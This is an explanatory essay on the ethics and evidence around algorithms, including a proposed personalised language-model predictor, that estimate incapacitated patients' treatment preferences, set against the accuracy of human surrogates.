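# Objections to algorithms that stand in for human surrogates in treatment decisions

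## How decisions are made for patients who cannot decide, and what an algorithm would do

A preference predictor is an algorithm that estimates which medical treatment a patient would have chosen if they were still able to choose. The idea dates from 2007. Early designs were statistical models based on surveys, and recent ones are language models adapted to one person's emails and medical records. Most are meant to help the people who now make these decisions, usually relatives, and a few are meant to replace them.

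### Deciding for someone else

Doctors ordinarily need a patient's agreement before they treat. An incapacitated patient cannot give it, because he or she cannot understand, weigh or communicate a treatment decision. Incapacity may be temporary, as it often is with delirium, or permanent. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack capacity when key medical decisions come up, as do around 40 to 45% of psychiatric inpatients.

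A surrogate then has to decide, usually a spouse, child or other relative, and sometimes a person the patient appointed in advance. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) explains that in many parts of the world, surrogates for adults may not simply follow their own preferences, or even do what they think would be best. They must use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. The paper separates two elements in this standard. The first is the counterfactual question of what this patient would choose now if she had the capacity. The second is the moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. An algorithm could at most help with the counterfactual question. Making it more accurate would not resolve whether the answer ought to settle the treatment.

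According to Funer and Hempeler, surrogates and clinicians usually look first to wishes the patient actually expressed, ideally in a planning conversation with health professionals or in an advance directive, a document in which a person who can still decide records treatment wishes or names a surrogate. If there are no such wishes, they reconstruct the patient's presumed wishes from her values, past choices and remarks on related topics. If she never had capacity, or if nobody knows anything about her values, they decide according to her best interests, meaning what is best for her overall. This order does not apply everywhere. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents in care planning, describes a country where doctors deciding about resuscitation need not follow a care plan or an appointed proxy, though they should consider the patient's best interests.

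A preference predictor belongs at the middle step, as one way of working out a patient's presumed wishes. It ranks below an advance directive, and Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for this. First, a directive is direct evidence of a preference that the patient formed and stated, whereas a prediction is an inference. Second, following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, they treat a directive as a performative act, because the person exercises the right to decide by writing it. Even an accurate prediction concerns a choice that nobody made. The proponents of predictors accept this ranking.

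### Why proponents want a predictor

Wendler (2021) observes in *A Call for a Patient Preference Predictor* that reliance on relatives has remained essentially unchanged for over 40 years. Proponents of algorithms think it works badly. Most people leave no advance directive, and existing directives are often too vague for the decision at hand. Relatives then have to guess, and in studies with hypothetical scenarios they guess wrong about a third of the time. Many also find the task distressing.

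If a surrogate's task is to choose as the patient would have chosen, then a surrogate who misreads the patient fails at it, however devoted he is. If an algorithm would misread fewer patients, adding its prediction to the discussion should bring treatment closer to what patients wanted, and a son or wife with some evidence of those wishes might find the decision easier to bear. This argument depends mostly on whether the algorithm would be more accurate than surrogates. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, the fullest statement of the original design, present greater accuracy as a hypothesis and call for a pilot study before anyone promotes the tool for wider use.

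The first "if" is also contestable, as the bioethicists who started the discussion saw. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reported that a preliminary "population-based treatment indicator" was as accurate as surrogates, and they expected a refined one to do better. They concluded that accuracy now favoured the indicator, while the value of giving loved ones a say favoured the family. They asked whether it matters more which decisions are made or who makes them, and left the question to further research.

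### The population-based predictor

The 2007 indicator applied one common view about life-saving treatment to 47 scenarios from earlier research on surrogates. Rid and Wendler proposed a much more detailed instrument, the Patient Preference Predictor (PPP, or P3 in some later papers). It relies on correlations between treatment preferences and personal characteristics such as age, gender, education, religiousness and previous experience of medical care.

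The raw material is a survey. A representative sample of adults in a region would answer some 110 to 130 questions. About 83 of these concern the respondents themselves: their circumstances, health and mood, their attitudes to religion, politics and death, and how much they have seen of hospitals. Six concern general goals, for instance whether to prolong life even at reduced quality. The remainder concern treatment, and here respondents would consider 10 to 20 scenarios in which they imagine being incapacitated. Each scenario specifies five things:

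1. how impaired the patient's mind is before treatment;
2. how burdensome and risky the treatment is, taken as a package of tests, procedures and rehabilitation;
3. the conditions in which the patient might end up, from excellent health to death;
4. how likely each of those outcomes is;
5. how long each would last.

In one of Rid and Wendler's examples, an unconscious patient faces a high-burden treatment that offers a good chance of good health for a normal lifespan, a low chance of 6 to 12 months in poor condition and a slight chance of death. The alternative is palliative care and death. Respondents would mark whether they want the treatment and how strongly they feel. Rid and Wendler prefer this format to questionnaires that name a disease and a procedure, such as gallbladder surgery for someone with Alzheimer's disease, because those leave out what the surgery would achieve. But the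 categories allow millions of combinations, so the designers have to work out which few differences people care about.

Statisticians would then fit a model that links the answers to the characteristics. Write $x$ for the characteristics of a particular patient and $s$ for the scenario that best fits her situation. The model's output is an estimate of

$$P(\text{refuses treatment} \mid x, s),$$

the probability that a person like her, in a situation like hers, would refuse. Rid and Wendler's own illustration is a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury, with a chance below 1% of recovering far enough to reason, remember and communicate. At the bedside, clinicians would sort her case into the five domains and her relatives would supply whatever personal details the records lack. Both steps leave room for mistakes. Clinicians may be unsure whether an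 impairment is moderate or severe, and a daughter whom they ask about her mother's religiousness may describe her own. Rid and Wendler would use the tool only where it is unclear both what the patient would want and which treatment would serve her clinical interests best.

### The personalised predictor

Critics of this design objected that even a correct prediction fails to respect a patient if it is based on what other people of her age and education prefer rather than on her own values and reasons. Lamanna and Byrne proposed an "autonomy algorithm" that would apply machine learning to health records and social media profiles, but still across whole populations. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues went further and proposed a predictor for each individual, the P4. Rid and Wendler are co-authors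 of the paper.

The P4 starts from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it receives. Developers would collect material by or about the patient, with her prior permission or, failing that, her surrogate's. This could include emails, blog posts, health records, transcripts of conversations with doctors, answers to questionnaires about hypothetical treatments, and choices in experiments that force people to trade one value against another. Relatives could add their own answers after the patient loses capacity. The developers would then fine-tune the model, training it further on this collection so that its output reflects the patient's particular features while it keeps its general command of language. They could give medical material more influence than, say, shopping history by training the model on it more times.

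Clinicians or relatives could then ask the P4 about the decision they face. Earp and colleagues want it to estimate which treatment the patient would prefer, how she would want others to decide for her (including how far to involve her family), and how certain she is of these preferences. In their opening case, S, a 26-year-old woman, has been in a persistent vegetative state for months after a cardiac arrest and left no directive. A population-based predictor might show that most young women of her background would refuse continued tube feeding, while a P4 might predict from her own writing that she would want it.

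A P4 could also give reasons for its predictions. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient called John. The system predicts that he would not want to be kept alive if he could not communicate with his family, and it cites a 1990 email in which he said so after a friend's father had a stroke. Relatives and doctors can check the email and argue about how much it should count. A numerical measure of confidence would be harder to provide. The 2024 proposal concedes that a language model can word an answer confidently whether or not the answer is well supported, so developers would need a separate way to estimate how likely the prediction is to be correct.

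The bioethicist Heidi Mertes has argued that it makes more sense to invest in advance directives, and ask people what they want, than to build a P4. Earp and colleagues reply that campaigns for directives have run for decades with limited uptake, and they cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. That is a fair reason to try something else, but it does not show that a P4 would do better. Versions that rely on questionnaires require people to think about incapacity while they are healthy and, according to the 2024 proposal itself, are likely to run into the same difficulties as directives. Versions that use existing emails and records avoid this problem, but the material is less relevant to medicine.

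No such system appears to be in clinical use. In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, Ahmad (2025) states that hospitals have not yet deployed them, which he attributes to ethical and technical limitations. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4. The closest thing to one is a predictor from Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and others that uses other machine-learning methods. They reported in 2025 that it did about as well as surrogates typically do, or better. Starke and Jox had earlier criticized the P4. Hospitals do use AI near the end of life for other purposes. The Mayo Clinic tool described in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI ‘heat map’ driving Mayo’s palliative care expansion* uses signals such as pain and caregiver stress to flag inpatients who may need palliative care, but it does not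 estimate what those patients would choose.

### Adviser, arbiter or replacement

How much a predictor would change treatment decisions depends on the authority a hospital gives it. The hospital could share the predictor's estimate with the surrogate, who may disregard it. It could use the estimate to settle disagreements between family and clinicians, or among relatives. Or it could replace the surrogate and choose the treatment from the estimate alone.

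Most proponents want the algorithm to advise rather than decide. Rid and Wendler would make their predictor part of the discussion between surrogates and clinicians. In the 2024 proposal, surrogates with legal authority decide what part a P4 should play. In 2026, Earp and colleagues add that families may choose not to consider its output, with a presumption in favour of using it where the patient is known to have wanted that. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the group, told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that nobody has to follow the AI blindly and that surrogates and doctors can give its predictions "some weight". An objection to letting a machine decide therefore doesn't apply to these proposals, unless the objector can show that its output would be treated as more than advice in practice.

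The line between advice and arbitration is not always clear. Funer and Hempeler report that Rid and Wendler envisaged three uses: a discussion aid, a "weak default" that holds unless the surrogate objects, and a "strong default" that holds unless there are compelling reasons to think the prediction contradicts the patient's values. Only the discussion aid is purely advice, and the strong default comes close to arbitration. It is also tempting to use a P4 to arbitrate in S's case, because her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. Earp and colleagues quote Biller-Andorno and colleagues, who hold that a predictor would have to be demonstrably better than surrogates before anyone used it to question their judgment or resolve their disputes.

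A few writers do defend replacing human surrogates with algorithms. According to Earp and colleagues, Hubbard and Greenblum argue that predictors should replace the family if they are more accurate and less biased. Funer and Hempeler describe a narrower proposal, which would give a well-performing algorithm authority over the family only when the patient has no legally authorised surrogate.

Mrs K, an invented patient, is 78, has spent a week on a ventilator, cannot communicate and has left no advance directive. Her son wants the ventilation to continue. A preference predictor estimates a 72% chance that she would refuse it.

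If the predictor is an adviser, a doctor tells the son the figure and he decides. He may treat it as information about his mother or think the model has missed something about her, but if he still wants to continue, the ventilator stays on. Under a weak default, the plan would be to stop unless he objected. Under a strong default, he would also need evidence, such as a conversation last year in which she said she would want every chance. If the predictor is an arbiter, it matters only if the doctors favour stopping, and then the 72% decides the dispute against him. If the predictor replaces him and the hospital acts on whichever answer is more likely, ventilation ends whatever he says.

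## What it would mean for a prediction to be wrong

Suppose the hospital stops Mrs K's ventilator because the predictor gave a 72% chance that she would refuse it, and her son insists that the prediction was wrong. He can only be right if there is a correct answer, which developers call the ground truth, to compare the prediction with. A weather forecaster learns the ground truth the next day, but Mrs K cannot provide it. Before anyone looks for a substitute, they have to settle what the predictor was supposed to predict.

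A predictor can get its probabilities right and still lead to the wrong treatment for an individual patient. An estimate of 72% that she would have refused the ventilator allows for the possibility that she wanted it, so her case alone could not refute the estimate. If 28 of 100 patients with the same estimate would have wanted to stay on the ventilator, the estimate is exactly right for the group. But a hospital that always acts on the likelier answer will take those 28 people off a ventilator they wanted. These are undertreatment errors, whereas keeping people on ventilators they would have refused is overtreatment.

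### What the predictor is supposed to predict

Biller-Andorno (2021), in *Up close and personal*, describes how her group in Zurich set out to build a predictor for resuscitation decisions and got stuck on what would count as a correct prediction. They could have trained it to predict the resuscitation status a patient had, the one the patient would have wanted, the one doctor and patient would probably agree on, the likelihood that staff would in fact attempt resuscitation, or the status that would probably be best for the patient. Only the status the patient would have wanted corresponds to substituted judgment, while the status that would be best for the patient is a matter of best interests. Hospital records contain plenty of data on what status patients had and what staff did, but a system trained on those data would learn the hospital's habits, including the bad ones.

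Even "what the patient would have wanted" can mean at least four things:

- her choice, meaning the treatment she would in fact pick if someone could ask her today;
- her values, meaning the treatment that best fits her lasting commitments, whether or not she would pick it;
- her words, meaning what she said or wrote about such treatment in the past;
- her present wishes, meaning what she wants now, as the person her illness has made her.

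Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025) note in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* that nearly all clinical ethicists will at some point have asked what a patient would choose, which Brudney calls the "Hypothetical Question". But Schwan, a commentator on the personalized patient preference predictor (P4), asked its designers, Earp and colleagues, whether they wanted to predict the patient's choice or the option most consistent with her values. They answered that they meant her values. They gave the example of a patient whose morbid fear of needles kept her from consenting to intravenous drugs while she had capacity. They do not think doctors should withhold such drugs because of that fear once she has lost capacity.

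In a hypothetical case, a patient with a severe infection needs antibiotics through a drip. She has twice walked out of clinics to avoid a needle and has told friends she will never have one, but she badly wants to see her daughter grow up. She is now confused but calm, and holds out her arm when the nurse brings the drip. An algorithm predicts that she would refuse it.

| Target | Correct answer for this patient | The output "she would refuse" |
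|---|---|---|
| Her choice | Refuse, because the fear would stop her again | Right |
| Her values | Accept, because she wants to recover | Wrong |
| Her words | Refuse, because that is what she told her friends | Right |
| Her present wishes | Accept, as far as her behaviour shows any | Wrong |

Earp and colleagues would count this output as an error. They don't want a P4 to reproduce decisions that come from irrational fear, weakness of will or a passing mood, and they expect a patient's choices to match her values in most cases anyway. That seems sensible for a fear of needles. It is harder to apply to someone who refuses dialysis because she dreads dependence on a machine. One doctor might call that dread an irrational fear, and another might call it a value. Whoever decides which it is also determines which predictions are correct. And while she could still speak, the patient was entitled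 to refuse treatment even for bad reasons.

Their answer also fits awkwardly with how they propose to test the system. They endorse the established method, which is to give people with capacity hypothetical scenarios and compare the predictions with the treatments those people say they would choose. If the woman with the needle phobia took part, she would probably mark "refuse". A P4 that did what its designers want would predict "accept", and the test would count that as a mistake.

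If a prediction is meant to match what the patient said, someone still has to decide whether a recorded remark was a treatment wish at all. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports a warning from the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care, that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as an expressed wish. They may conflict with what the family remembers, and the meaning of an earlier statement may have changed since.

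Earp and colleagues would have clinicians ask a patient about her present wishes, as far as she can express any. These wishes may be clues to what she wanted before and may deserve weight in their own right. But serious illness can change what people care about, so even a patient who recovers and is glad of the treatment may be expressing a view she did not hold when she fell ill.

### Whether there is a settled preference to predict

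All of this assumes that the patient has a preference to discover. Some critics doubt it, and their objection can be set out in three steps:

1. A prediction of what someone wants can be right only if she has a reasonably settled preference about the decision.
2. Many patients have no such preference. What they say depends on when someone asks, how ill they are, what they know and how the question is put.
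3. For these patients, a predictor's output merely reproduces the answer that one way of asking would have produced.

The second step has some experimental support. *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions* (Becker, Gross and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 206 junior doctors in six Swiss teaching hospitals to one of two ways of talking about resuscitation with newly admitted patients. Some learned to use a checklist and a decision aid, which had pictures of resuscitation and of a patient on a ventilator and a graph of realistic outcomes. The others attended a workshop of the same length on general communication skills. Among patients whose doctors had the decision aid, 50.0% (685 of 1,370) chose not to have resuscitation, compared with 37.2% (481 of 1,293) of the other doctors' patients.

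The two groups of patients were similar in age and illness, so the gap of almost 13 percentage points is probably due to the conversations. For about one patient in eight, the recorded preference depended on which kind of doctor visited. The difference remained when the researchers reviewed the records 30 days after discharge (48.0% against 36.7%). Because they compared groups and did not ask the same patients again later, the trial cannot show how often individuals change their minds.

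These patients may still have had real preferences. According to Becker and colleagues, fewer than 20% of people whose hearts stop in hospital survive to discharge, and patients often overestimate their chances. Those who had the structured discussion knew more about resuscitation (4.0 points out of 6, against 3.2) and were less uncertain about their decision. Perhaps their wishes about how to live stayed the same, and they learned that resuscitation was less likely to achieve what they wanted. If so, an algorithm could still try to predict what a patient would choose if she were well informed. But developers who trained it on ordinary hospital records would mostly be teaching it the less informed answers. Pressure could also explain part of the difference, since patients who had the structured discussion reported slightly more of it (0.7 on a scale of 0 to 10, against 0.4), though this seems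 too small to explain much.

The Swiss figures also show how much the answer depends on the circumstances. The researchers asked separately about intensive care if the patient deteriorated without a cardiac arrest, for example from a severe infection. Of the 1,370 patients who had the structured discussion, 685 refused resuscitation and 1,070 wanted intensive care, so at least $685 + 1070 - 1370 = 385$ gave both answers. Whether a patient would want resuscitation is therefore a poor guide to whether she would want other life-sustaining treatment.

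According to *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, the predictor that Starke, Jox and others tested in 2025 used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict only whether a person would want resuscitation if her heart and breathing stopped. Its answer would not settle much for Mrs K, whose heart is still beating. Rid and Wendler try to deal with this problem by using detailed scenarios. Biller-Andorno's group arrived at a model that needs each patient's preferences about particular outcomes, which she says advance care planning is only beginning to collect.

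Predicting values instead of choices does not remove the difficulty. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* describes a survey of 810 patients aged 50 and over, who rated the importance of eight values such as comfort and long life. The researchers had predicted 24 correlations between the ratings. Fourteen were statistically significant, but nearly all were negligible in size and some were in the unexpected direction. For instance, people who cared more about avoiding suffering also cared very slightly more about living as long as possible ($r = 0.08$). They were not necessarily confused, since most people want both comfort and a long life and can rate both as important. In a treatment decision they may have to give one up, and the ratings don't show which.

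Earp and colleagues reply to the instability objection by arguing that if unstable preferences disqualify predictions, they also cast doubt on advance directives and on the memories of relatives, who cannot know a nonexistent preference any better than an algorithm can.

Suppose a woman asked repeatedly about a treatment would refuse it 80% of the time. A predictor that always answers "refuse" agrees with her 80% of the time. If each answer is independent of the last, her own earlier answer agrees with her later one only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. A good predictor could therefore, in principle, be a better guide to her answer than her own last statement, but even the best possible one would disagree with her one time in five.

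Comparing an algorithm with a relative works only if the relative's job is also to predict what the patient would want. A patient with no settled view may need someone to decide for her, and a better estimate of her preference would not meet that need.

Sharadin, a philosopher and longtime critic of preference predictors, thinks the prediction may be as unsettled as the preference. *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* (Sharadin 2019) points out that designers must decide which inputs to include and how to weight them, and that several combinations will be reasonable. If one reasonable model predicts that Mrs K would refuse and another that she would accept, her son needs a reason to trust one over the other. Sharadin's later commentary on the P4, *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, argues that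 language models make this worse, because the politeness, punctuation and word choice of a prompt can alter their answers. Earp and colleagues accept that this is a problem and suggest restricting users to prompts that developers have tested thoroughly. This would reduce the variation but would not show which of the reasonable models is correct.

He also fears that systems built to maximise accuracy will end up shaping what people want, as recommendation systems on video platforms may do, because one way to predict preferences more accurately is to make them more predictable. This seems unlikely for a model that is trained once on old emails and consulted only after the patient has lost capacity, when she cannot react to it. It is more plausible if a P4 fills in a draft advance directive for a healthy person to approve, as Ballantyne and Style have suggested. Someone with no firm view on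 feeding tubes may just accept the draft, and the prediction will then look correct because she signed it.

### When a correct prediction may still fail the patient

Sharadin's main objection is that acting on a prediction may fail to respect the patient even when she has a settled preference and the predictor identifies it correctly.

The 2007 proposal *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* contains a good test case. A 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia, and nobody knows whether he would want antibiotics. A computer would estimate his answer partly from his ethnicity, and he might find it bizarre that this helped decide his treatment.

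Sharadin compares this with criminal sentencing. He thinks a judge should consider only what actually bears on this offender's disposition to reoffend, and should ignore the reoffending rate among people of his race. Likewise, a decision about resuscitation should rest only on what disposes this patient for or against it. A population-based predictor relies on correlations across groups, which do not dispose her to anything. He concludes that a decision based on it threatens her autonomy, even if she happens to get the treatment she wanted.

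Legal scholars discuss the same problem using a case in which a blue bus kills a man and one company owns 99% of the blue buses in town. Many of these scholars think a court should not hold the company liable on that figure alone, although 99% is far above the usual standard of proof in civil cases. The figure leaves out how the company trains its drivers or maintains its brakes.

Defenders of the population-based predictor reject Sharadin's premise that respect depends on the kind of evidence used. They distinguish a predictor from a reason. The computer uses the man's ethnicity as a clue to what he prefers, much as an accent is a clue to where someone grew up, and not as a reason to withhold antibiotics or even as a cause of his preference. If the patient is treated as he wanted, they argue, his life goes on (or ends) in accordance with his own values, whatever evidence led to the treatment.

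They also think the comparison with courts is misleading. A court presumes innocence, or no liability, and requires good evidence to overcome that presumption. Predictors are for cases in which neither the patient's wishes nor her medical interests favour one option, so there is no presumption to overcome and no reason to exclude evidence. They add that bare statistics would decide the outcome only if the hospital followed the prediction whatever the family said. Otherwise, relatives can explain how the patient differs from otherwise similar people.

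The distinction between predictors and reasons seems sound, and most people would presumably rather get the treatment they want than one they don't want, chosen for reasons they endorse. The claim that there is no presumption to overcome is weaker. Many people would want better evidence before stopping Mrs K's ventilator than before leaving it on, since only one of these decisions can be reversed. But that concerns how strong the evidence must be, and it would apply to her son's guess too. Sharadin's objection still supports a narrower conclusion, that a patient who would have hated others using her race or age in this way has a claim to have that wish considered. Defenders of the predictor agree that such a wish counts against using it.

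The P4's designers have a second reply. They can grant that respect requires individual evidence but deny that the objection applies to the P4, because it draws on the patient's own writing. Sharadin assumes for the sake of argument that they are right and moves on to other objections.

Starke and Jox (2024) argue in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that evidence about the individual patient is not enough. They point out that a correct prediction could be pure luck, so respect for the patient must also depend on how someone reaches the decision. They think it requires understanding the patient's reasoning and applying it, which only someone who knows her and her life story can do. They also hold that only another autonomous agent can fully respect a person's autonomy, which rules out any software, however accurate.

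Earp and colleagues deny that a surrogate must understand the patient's reasons. It helps a family to know that Grandpa would not want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody can say why. They add that relatives predict patients' preferences poorly, which suggests that few have the deep understanding that Starke and Jox describe. But someone can understand a person well and still misjudge what she would choose in an unfamiliar situation, so poor predictions are weaker evidence against such understanding than they seem.

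The claim about agents counts against letting a machine decide alone. It does not obviously count against letting a daughter decide after she reads a prediction and compares it with what she knows of her father, since she is as autonomous as she was before. Starke and Jox reply that in practice she would not feel free to disregard a predictor with a better record than her own. That is an empirical question about how people treat advice, and no definition of autonomy can settle it.

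Annoni rejects an assumption that both camps usually make, that substituted judgment respects autonomy. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) reports his exchange with Earp and colleagues. Annoni argues that autonomy involves taking part in the decision, and an incapacitated patient takes no part in a prediction, however accurate. Earp and colleagues replied that a P4 draws on what the patient herself said and did, and so stays connected to her authentic values. Annoni still held that a preference has to come from "some specific act of self-determination", and he does not count inclinations detected in her emails as such an act.

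Earp and colleagues keep to the standard view that treating people in line with their earlier values respects the autonomy they once had. Part of this dispute may be about the word "autonomy". Annoni's point explains why an advance directive should take priority over any prediction, which proponents of predictors already accept. But it doesn't favor human surrogates, because when a son correctly guesses that his mother would refuse a ventilator, she has not exercised her autonomy either. If Annoni is right, supporters of predictors and supporters of substituted judgment by relatives both need other grounds, such as that patients fare better when treatment suits their values.

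### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani agrees with the P4's designers that evidence about the individual matters, and argues that this is why they should not build it. On her reading, a P4's output should match what the patient would have chosen and rest on evidence about the patient's own beliefs and commitments. If the patient's digital records contain such evidence, the family could look at it directly, and the P4 is unnecessary. If they do not, the P4 falls back on patterns from its general training data, which does not help anyone who wanted to avoid population statistics. It may also mislead, because it produces a prediction whether or not the records contain such evidence.

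She illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice told a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A P4 trained on her messages correctly predicts that she would refuse life support. But her family would learn more from the message itself, because they could see that it was recent, that she trusted the friend, and that it came in a long and serious conversation. Fine-tuning loses these details. In another version, Alice left nothing relevant, but the P4's output still states that she wants life support, as though there were evidence for it.

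The third version is the most realistic. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said that she agreed. Recently she has told a friend in confidence that she has doubts, while telling her family what they expect to hear. A fine-tuned model will tend to reproduce the view that appears most often, so Marchegiani expects it to predict that Alice wants to stay on life support. Developers could give important sources extra weight, but here both views appear in private conversations from the same period. Marchegiani adds that if developers already knew which conversation mattered most, they could read it instead of relying on the model's prediction.

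Her alternative, the Patient Preference Retriever, would find passages instead of composing answers. One version would work as follows:

1. Software divides the patient's emails, messages and posts into passages and keeps the date and source of each.
2. It converts every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A clinician enters the question, and a language model turns it into two opposing statements, one in favour of the treatment and one against.
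4. The software converts these statements into vectors as well and finds the passages closest to each.
5. It displays those passages word for word, sorted into for and against, with links to the originals.

Alice's relatives might see an email in which she says life on machines is not living, next to a comment on a news story in which she says giving up while there is hope would be the worst thing. They and the doctors would then decide how to interpret these remarks.

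This changes the target from what Alice would choose to what she said, so the possible mistakes change too. The retriever cannot invent a preference for her, but it can miss the one message that mattered or rank a joke first. The wording of the two opposing statements will also affect what it finds. These mistakes are easier to check for than errors in a bare prediction, if someone reads the text surrounding the quotations. Marchegiani admits that the risk to privacy is greater, because relatives may discover an affair or a loss of faith that the patient had kept from them. She suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results before the family sees them.

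The weak point in Marchegiani's argument is her claim that the records either contain the relevant evidence or do not. Much of what people know about each other falls in between. A woman may never have mentioned ventilators, but have turned down two operations, complained about every night in hospital and given up a good job to live by the sea. No single passage in her records states her preference, but together they suggest one. Marchegiani would object that any inference from these passages relies on how other people with similar histories tend to choose. But the woman's son would rely on the same kind of general knowledge, and people would still take his judgment to be about his mother. A retriever would leave him to combine the evidence himself, and it is unknown whether he would do this better than a model.

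She concedes that only testing can show how accurate a P4 would be without direct evidence. She wants any test to compare the P4 with her retriever as well as with unaided surrogates, and thinks a P4 would probably have to do significantly better to make up for its lack of transparency.

Marchegiani also doubts a study that proponents cite. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind simulated 1,052 people from interviews and reproduced their survey answers about 85% as consistently as the participants did two weeks later. But the researchers gave the model each interview transcript along with the question, without fine-tuning it, and Marchegiani expects that years of emails would be too long for this method. If the emails did fit, a model could work from the original messages, including their dates and recipients, and much of her complaint about fine-tuning would no longer apply.

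## How often relatives and algorithms get it wrong

Researchers have studied for decades how often relatives misjudge what treatment patients want. They know much less about how often algorithms do. Since the crude indicator of 2007, there has been one sizeable study of real people's answers, which covered a single treatment, and a few exercises with invented patients.

### How well relatives predict

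Researchers test relatives on hypothetical cases too, asking them to predict how people who can still decide would answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* quotes one such case, in which a major stroke has left the patient in a coma for months and unable to breathe without a machine.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 of these studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies covered 151 scenarios, more than 90% of them about treatment needed to save or sustain life. In total, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates correctly predicted what the patient wanted 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and those who had already discussed treatment with the patient were not significantly more accurate.

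A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a similar overall level of agreement, with a median of 71% and the middle half of the figures between 64% and 75%. But accuracy varies greatly by scenario. In Matheis-Kraft's 1997 study of 60 pairs, it ranged from 17% to 97%. Two of the older studies in this review suggest talking may help after all. In Sulmasy's 1994 study of 50 pairs, prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and Matheis-Kraft's surrogates did better after they had listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher.

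A more recent study, *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), used a Swiss national survey of people aged 50 and over in which couples reported their own wishes and guessed each other's. Of 667 respondents, 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation, not counting those who ticked "no idea". Over 80% thought they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well. They scored about half a point higher, out of three, than people who said they knew little, so their confidence had some basis. Some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, in which case the real error rate is higher.

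When relatives are wrong, they often project their own preferences onto the patient, and Meier and colleagues cite evidence that they lean towards more aggressive treatment than patients want. That lean does not appear in every study. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered a hypothetical choice between a clot-dissolving drug and a procedure to remove the clot. Seventeen surrogates wrongly predicted that the patient would refuse the procedure, and nine wrongly predicted that the patient would want it.

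### Better than chance, but what is chance?

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, and Rid and Wendler call them "only somewhat better". Surrogates' 68% accuracy is clearly better than a coin toss, but a coin toss is a poor comparison when most patients want the same thing, because always giving the most popular answer would also beat it, without any knowledge of the patient.

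In the same stroke study, when the choice was between the clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates agreed with patients in 192 of 200 cases, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered "yes" every time would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who refused.

Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, which compares the observed agreement $A$ with the agreement $C$ that two people would reach by luck if each said "yes" as often as they did here:

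$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}.$$

Patients and surrogates each said "yes" 97.5% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is $C = 0.975^2 + 0.025^2 \approx 0.951$. Kappa is about 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Across the study's four scenarios, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time on average, but kappa never rose above 0.18.

The Swiss couples did no better on one of their questions, which asked about an accident or stroke after which they would probably never regain the capacity to decide. In that situation, 94.6% would forgo all life-prolonging measures, so predicting "forgo" for everybody would have been right 94.6% of the time. Only 81.3% of respondents predicted their partner's answer correctly. Excluding those who had no idea, the figure is $81.3/(81.3 + 8.4) \approx 91\%$.

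Relatives may still know something useful. A wife may know that her husband is one of the 5% who would want everything done. If few wives know this, and others wrongly believe it about their own husbands, wives will score lower overall than the stranger, but the stranger has no chance of identifying the husbands who would want everything done.

### The Swiss algorithm

Any algorithm must be judged by the same comparison. The best available test is in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, which reports three models that predict resuscitation preferences, based on 1,811 participants from the same Swiss survey as the couples. One model used demographic data, another added information likely to be in health records, and the third added richer information about the individual's preferences. The researchers used fivefold cross-validation, training each model on four-fifths of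 the participants and testing it on the remaining fifth, until every fifth had served as the test. The best model's average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three predicted preferences more accurately than the participants' partners did.

In the Code & Cure podcast episode *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, the hosts, a doctor and an AI researcher, recall that partners scored around 58%, the demographic model above 60% and the most personal model above 70%. They add that many partners answered "I don't know".

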